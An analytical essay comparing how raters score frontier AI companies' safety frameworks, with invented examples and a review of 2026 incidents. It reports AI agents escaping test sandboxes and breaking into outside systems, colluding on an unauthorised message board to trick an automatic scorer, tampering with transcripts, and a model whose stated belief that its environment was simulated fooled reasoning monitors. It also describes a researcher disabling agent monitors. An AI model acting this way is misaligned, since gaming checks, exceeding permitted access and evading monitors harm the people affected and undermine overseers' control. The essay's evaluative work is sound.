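The institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for Safety Frameworks, a passing grade, although neither has a published framework. It failed DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework either. The institute says that companies without a framework gained marks only for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic, but reviewers also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud credit for having safety teams. xAI, which does have a framework, received a D, only one step above their D-.

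The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It says the same about DeepSeek, which is also Chinese, so this can't explain why DeepSeek's rating differs. The domain is supposed to cover published frameworks, and a D- could give readers the impression that these companies have a weak framework, though a reviewer may reasonably think that a safety team makes it more likely that someone is checking the safeguards.

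SaferAI gives a zero for anything a company's framework doesn't address, but it leaves out companies that have no framework, and this omission makes the industry look better. Giving zero to the six companies that broke their Seoul promise to publish a framework would lower the median score from 18% to 13.5%.

AI Lab Watch gave companies little credit for safeguards they said little about. Between July and September 2025, Stein-Perlman raised OpenAI's score for misuse prevention from 5% to 9%. Google DeepMind's score stayed at 4%, although the company had started relying on its largely undocumented classifiers during that time.

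Reviewers on the same panel can also interpret a lack of evidence differently. When the institute's reviewers graded whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found that there was "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. A lack of reports is weak evidence of good conduct at a company where staff have no clear way to report retaliation.

### How the scores are combined

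Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 21.6% to 21.0% if SaferAI gave risk treatment 40% of the total weight instead of 25% and split the rest equally among the other three dimensions, so their order in its ratings depends on how much weight mitigations get. No change of weights on AI Lab Watch could put Meta ahead, because Google DeepMind scored higher in all seven categories. The doubts Stein-Perlman expressed about his numbers when he announced the scorecard therefore matter less for this comparison than for closer ones.

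Because the institute averages its reviewers' grades, a company can pass even if one reviewer fails it. For example, three Ds and an F would average 0.75, which the institute would publish as a D-.

All three raters also let a good score in one area make up for a bad one in another. That can be misleading for safeguards, because an attacker who steals a model's weights doesn't have to get past its filters. If AI Lab Watch instead scored each company by its weakest area among scheming, misuse and extreme security, Google DeepMind would come first with 4%, ahead of Anthropic with 3% and OpenAI with 0%. Anthropic's lead on misuse prevention therefore depends partly on ignoring its score for security, though differences of a few points don't prove that Google DeepMind is safer.

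### Two invented companies

Suppose two companies, Vault and Quill, have equally dangerous models. Like the invented company with the filter, each has to block 95% of harmful requests to cut a yearly risk of 20% to 1%.

Vault's safeguards block 99% of requests in tests by skilled attackers, which leaves a risk of 0.2% a year. Vault doesn't publish the tests, and in its two-page framework it promises only "appropriate safeguards". In its long framework, Quill states the 95% target, describes each layer of defence and promises regular stress tests. But its safeguards block only 70% of requests, which leaves a risk of 6% a year, thirty times Vault's. Quill doesn't publish that result.

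SaferAI might give Vault 10% for defining its deployment measures and 0% for proof, and Quill 90% and 25%. Their deployment scores would be

Vault: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6%

Quill: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 25 = 64%

That difference would add about 2.5 points to Quill's overall lead. Quill would gain more points elsewhere for its numerical target and monitoring plans.

The Future of Life Institute's panel would be more likely to notice the difference, because it sees benchmark results. Suppose it gave Vault a D for its framework and a B for Current Harms, and gave Quill the reverse. The companies would tie on those two domains, and their ranking would depend on the other four. Vault could also describe its tests in the company survey, but the institute would have to take the answer on trust, and Quill could falsely claim equally good tests.

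Stein-Perlman would have little to analyse in either case. Vault hasn't made an argument, and Quill has stated a target without showing that it met it. AI Lab Watch might give Quill a few points for being better prepared on paper. If both companies simply declared that their safeguards were good enough, he would have to judge how plausible that was from what else he knew about them.

Quill would also score higher on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. If the safeguards included refusal training, Quill would earn points for listing its mitigations and matching them to risks. Neither company would get the efficacy point without publishing its results. If Quill published them, readers could at least find the failure in Stanford CRFM's report on the company.

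A rater that attacked both models itself would be the most likely to rank Vault first. Those attacks would still test only for misuse through the companies' own services, and couldn't show whether someone could steal the weights.

Stelling and colleagues concede that outsiders can't tell companies like Vault and Quill apart without independent audits. They defend Vault's low score by saying that their criteria cover practices companies should document publicly. This is a good defence of underrating Vault, because any company could claim to have unpublished tests if raters took its word for them, and Vault can raise its score by publishing more. But the argument doesn't excuse overrating Quill, because someone who relied on Quill's score would be trusting a safeguard that fails.

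There is some reason to think real companies might resemble Quill. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company outside the five in the table above got the highest mark. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies. They also consider the possibility that companies with less capable models can publish ambitious plans more easily because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

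### Why agreement is weak confirmation

SaferAI's risk treatment scores and the institute's grades put the five companies in the same order. Two random rankings of five companies would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But it doesn't show that two independent investigations reached the same conclusion.

The Future of Life Institute's panel graded the frameworks on SaferAI's indicators and relied partly on SaferAI's evidence. All three raters also depend on what the companies publish, so a company that overstated its test results could mislead them all.

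The connection between the institute and SaferAI may have been even closer in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), an evidence sheet from that July, lists percentages for each company under headings that match SaferAI's. If reviewers saw these percentages before choosing their letter grades, they could easily have been influenced by them. Even under matching headings, the scores can differ. The sheet gives Meta 69% for risk modelling and xAI 1%, while SaferAI's later paper gives them 41% and 31%, though xAI had published a new framework in between.

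An invented example illustrates how much shared evidence matters. Suppose that half of all safeguards are adequate, and that a rater approves 80% of the adequate ones and 20% of the inadequate ones. If one rater approves a safeguard, there is an 80% chance that it is adequate. If a second rater judges independently and also approves it, the chance rises to about 94%. If the second rater always copies the first, the chance stays at 80%. If the second rater copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, a second approval raises the chance only to about 86%.

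Nobody knows how much the real raters' judgements overlap. The institute's reviewers are experts who can reject SaferAI's view of the evidence, and they consider newer versions of the frameworks, so their agreement with SaferAI should be some evidence that a judgement is correct. That evidence is stronger for whether a framework contains a particular commitment, which they can check by reading it, than for whether a safeguard works, which none of them can observe from the documents.

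Groups that run their own tests provide more independent evidence. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood its attacks in July 2026, while it broke those on Google's and xAI's for under $300 each. This fits the other raters' view that Anthropic and OpenAI have the better mitigations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also publishes results from its own jailbreak tests, which use private questions so that developers can't train on them.

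### Do the ratings complement each other?

Stelling and colleagues say the assessments complement each other, despite apparent contradictions, because they measure different aspects of safety. The Future of Life Institute also says SaferAI's and Stein-Perlman's work complements its own.

This answer works well for Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta can have slightly firmer written commitments while Google DeepMind does far more safety research, so a reader who wants to know about commitments and research needs both ratings. A regulator checking whether a company has kept its promises would find SaferAI's marks more useful, and someone deciding whether to believe a particular safety claim would learn more from Stein-Perlman's analysis.

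But the reply also weakens the case for treating agreement between raters as confirmation. If SaferAI measures written commitments and AI Lab Watch measures preparation, Anthropic's first place on both doesn't confirm either result, though it is some evidence that the company does well in more than one respect. An average of the raters' overall scores would also be hard to interpret, because it would mix security, research, governance and the wording of policies in proportions that nobody chose.

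Some of the disagreements are also real, such as the one between SaferAI and Stein-Perlman over Google DeepMind's security levels. Reading both assessments clarifies the disagreement, but readers still have to decide which attackers the security needs to stop before they can judge whether it is sufficient.

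## Incidents and confidential reviews as a check on the scores

In the summer of 2026, four leading AI companies disclosed or confirmed that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into other organisations' computer systems. That year, outside reviewers with access to confidential data also examined some companies' claims about risk. The scores compared above reflect almost none of this.

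### Models that got out of their tests

Companies usually test how well a model can hack by giving it practice targets inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. They often switch off the safeguards they use for customers, since those would hide what the model can do. Keeping the test harmless then depends mostly on the sandbox's isolation.

In July, OpenAI's models got out of their sandboxes and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the models found software flaws that nobody had known about. The company could therefore have truthfully made the first two of the five claims about this mitigation, that it existed and that staff had tested it, even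 though it wasn't good enough. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed a warning sign, disallowed internet access, in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp what it meant, and the tests resumed.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It added a fourth on 9 September. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but its September assessment concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments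 had been isolated as intended.

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute also reported a case in August, but it did not involve a failure of isolation because the institute had deliberately given Claude internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

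METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the OpenAI case. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of their report. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports under the same title that about 1,200 AI agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

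The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, which show what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. They also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. Their findings are good evidence about how the agents behaved, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why the safeguards failed and whether the repairs are adequate.

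### Testing the safeguards afterwards

Both companies later checked whether safeguards they hadn't used would have helped. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it wasn't using them on these tests. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

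That claim needs some caution because, during its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make a monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current system includes those improvements, the retest shows that it can recognise an attack its developers had already studied, which is easier than catching a new one. Anthropic's ASL-3 tests avoided part of this problem by trying a retrained classifier on later attacks.

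Anthropic's retests gave mixed results. The classifiers that guard a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, and the classifiers that screen autonomous actions in its coding tool would have blocked two. New monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. The Future of Life Institute's panel had already questioned how reliable such monitoring is.

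Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

The retests make the incidents poor evidence against the safeguards that most of the raters examined, because an incident that happens while a filter is switched off doesn't test how well the filter works. The incidents do show that a company can have a useful safeguard and leave it off where it is needed, a problem Stein-Perlman had raised in 2025.

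### Isolation in the raters' criteria

None of the raters had a criterion specifically about isolating test environments.

SaferAI's containment criteria concern security and model theft. A company scores well by showing how it keeps thieves away from its model weights, whereas a sandbox has to stop the model from getting out. The two problems overlapped somewhat in OpenAI's case, because the agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, much as an intruder might. But a company could still earn full marks for protecting its weights without mentioning how it runs its hacking tests. SaferAI's deployment criteria don't cover those tests either, because they concern people who misuse a model.

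SaferAI's criteria for assurance processes are more relevant, since they deal with loss of control. OpenAI had the highest mark for evidence under these criteria. It received the disputed 50% for listing goals such as its models being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. In July 2026 its agents kept up an attack for days without human direction. SaferAI had never found that OpenAI met the goal, so the incident doesn't contradict the mark.

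The Future of Life Institute's indicator on internal monitoring and control was a better fit, though it concerns models that staff use inside the company and doesn't mention tests. The institute also had its new indicator for incidents, but its cutoff for evidence was 3 June 2026, and the first of these disclosures came in July. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, both before the cutoff, but the reviewers couldn't have known about either.

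AI Lab Watch's closest category was scheming risk prevention, because it covers control techniques that limit the harm a model can do even if it tries to cause harm. The low scores there fit the events of 2026 better than SaferAI's containment scores do. But Stein-Perlman gave every company a low score in that category, so an incident at any of them would have fit the scores. The models also don't seem to have been scheming. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it did, and Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tampered with transcripts mainly to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

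The Foundation Model Transparency Index has nothing comparable. Its mitigation indicators cover post-training and the theft of model weights, so a company could disclose everything about its sandboxes and earn no points for it.

### Why the incidents can't test a ranking

The four companies with known break-ins, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all scored higher than xAI on SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's overall ratings and on the Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks. Companies with very capable models probably run more demanding hacking tests, and some of them probably look harder for incidents and publish more of what they find. These differences are a more likely explanation for the pattern than the raters having ranked the companies in the wrong order.

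The number of tests alone could greatly affect how many incidents a company reports. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in every 47,000. If another company had the same safeguards and failure rate but had carried out only 10,000 such runs, it would have about an 81% chance of having no incidents, assuming each run carried an independent risk. If it had none, a rater who counted incidents would wrongly conclude that it was safer than Anthropic.

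The counts are even less informative because the runs weren't really independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one partner, so they are more like one mistake with several consequences than four separate measurements of the company's safeguards. Similarly, the hundreds of agents in OpenAI's case shared a message board and used each other's discoveries. It makes little sense to count that as 700 failures, though counting it as one would ignore its size.

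The difficulty of the test matters too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test they were taking, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A company that used easier tasks might have given its models less reason to look for a way out of the sandbox, even if its sandbox was no more secure.

Companies also differ in how thoroughly they search for incidents, which affects how many they find. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and it discovered the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. If the logs also recorded how many tests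 each company ran and under what conditions, raters could compare incident rates rather than individual incidents.

The incidents can still refute a specific claim. If a company had written that its sandboxes would contain its most capable models, one escape would prove it wrong. But the raters made no such prediction about isolation, so the incidents can't contradict their rankings.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

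Reviewers with internal access can look for weaknesses before they cause an incident. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its most extensive review was at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR had access to data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one, according to its own description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential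 RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than relying on Anthropic alone, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see.

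METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it disputed whether those models were still below Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but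 left out its uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute assumes that official reports are truthful, but this one could have misled a reviewer even if it was truthful.

In May, an earlier review by METR (2026) had found plainer faults in the same part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR thought the staff survey behind the argument was too small and too badly framed to support much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared. A rater who scores arguments would therefore mark Anthropic down for this report, though one who scores outcomes might not.

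### Risk estimates and tests of safeguards

These reviews of automated research concern the size of a risk, so in SaferAI's terms they bear mainly on the KRI side, and a reviewer can complete one without testing a safeguard. The invented company's filter blocks 97% of harmful requests, and the company believes that the yearly risk without the filter is 20%, which gives a residual risk of 0.6%, below its limit of 1%. Suppose a reviewer with access to confidential data finds that the unmitigated risk is 40%. The residual risk is then 40% × 0.03 = 1.2%, so the filter is not sufficient, even though it still blocks 97% of harmful requests. A different reviewer might accept the 20% but attack the filter and find that it blocks only 90% of harmful requests, which leaves a risk of 2%. The company needs both kinds of review because either error could put it over the limit.

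METR has also reviewed an argument about mitigations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August claims that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated, and an appendix covers sandboxing in training and evaluations, the kind of measure that had failed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who work only from documents can find a gap in an argument, as Stein-Perlman did from public ones, but they can't discover that someone has left an internet connection open.

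A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, according to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026). The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and, with modest effort, could disable or fool the existing monitors. But a real model would have had to do its planning where the monitors could read it, and METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

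Of all METR's work at Anthropic described here, this comes closest to third-party verification of a mitigation. It is also more useful than a percentage for "proof", because it identifies a weakness and the condition under which it matters. Its conclusion depends on how capable models are and whether they keep writing down their plans, so it could go out of date quickly.

METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees who may share confidential information. That is much broader access than it had at OpenAI.

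All these arrangements depend on the company's consent, but from 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits. It is the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How much the audits reveal about safeguards will depend on whether auditors examine effectiveness or only compliance with a developer's own rules. OpenAI's sandbox, which the company had tested and validated, might have passed a compliance audit in June 2026. Even a compliance auditor could check safeguards against a numerical target if the developer's framework set one, but few frameworks do.
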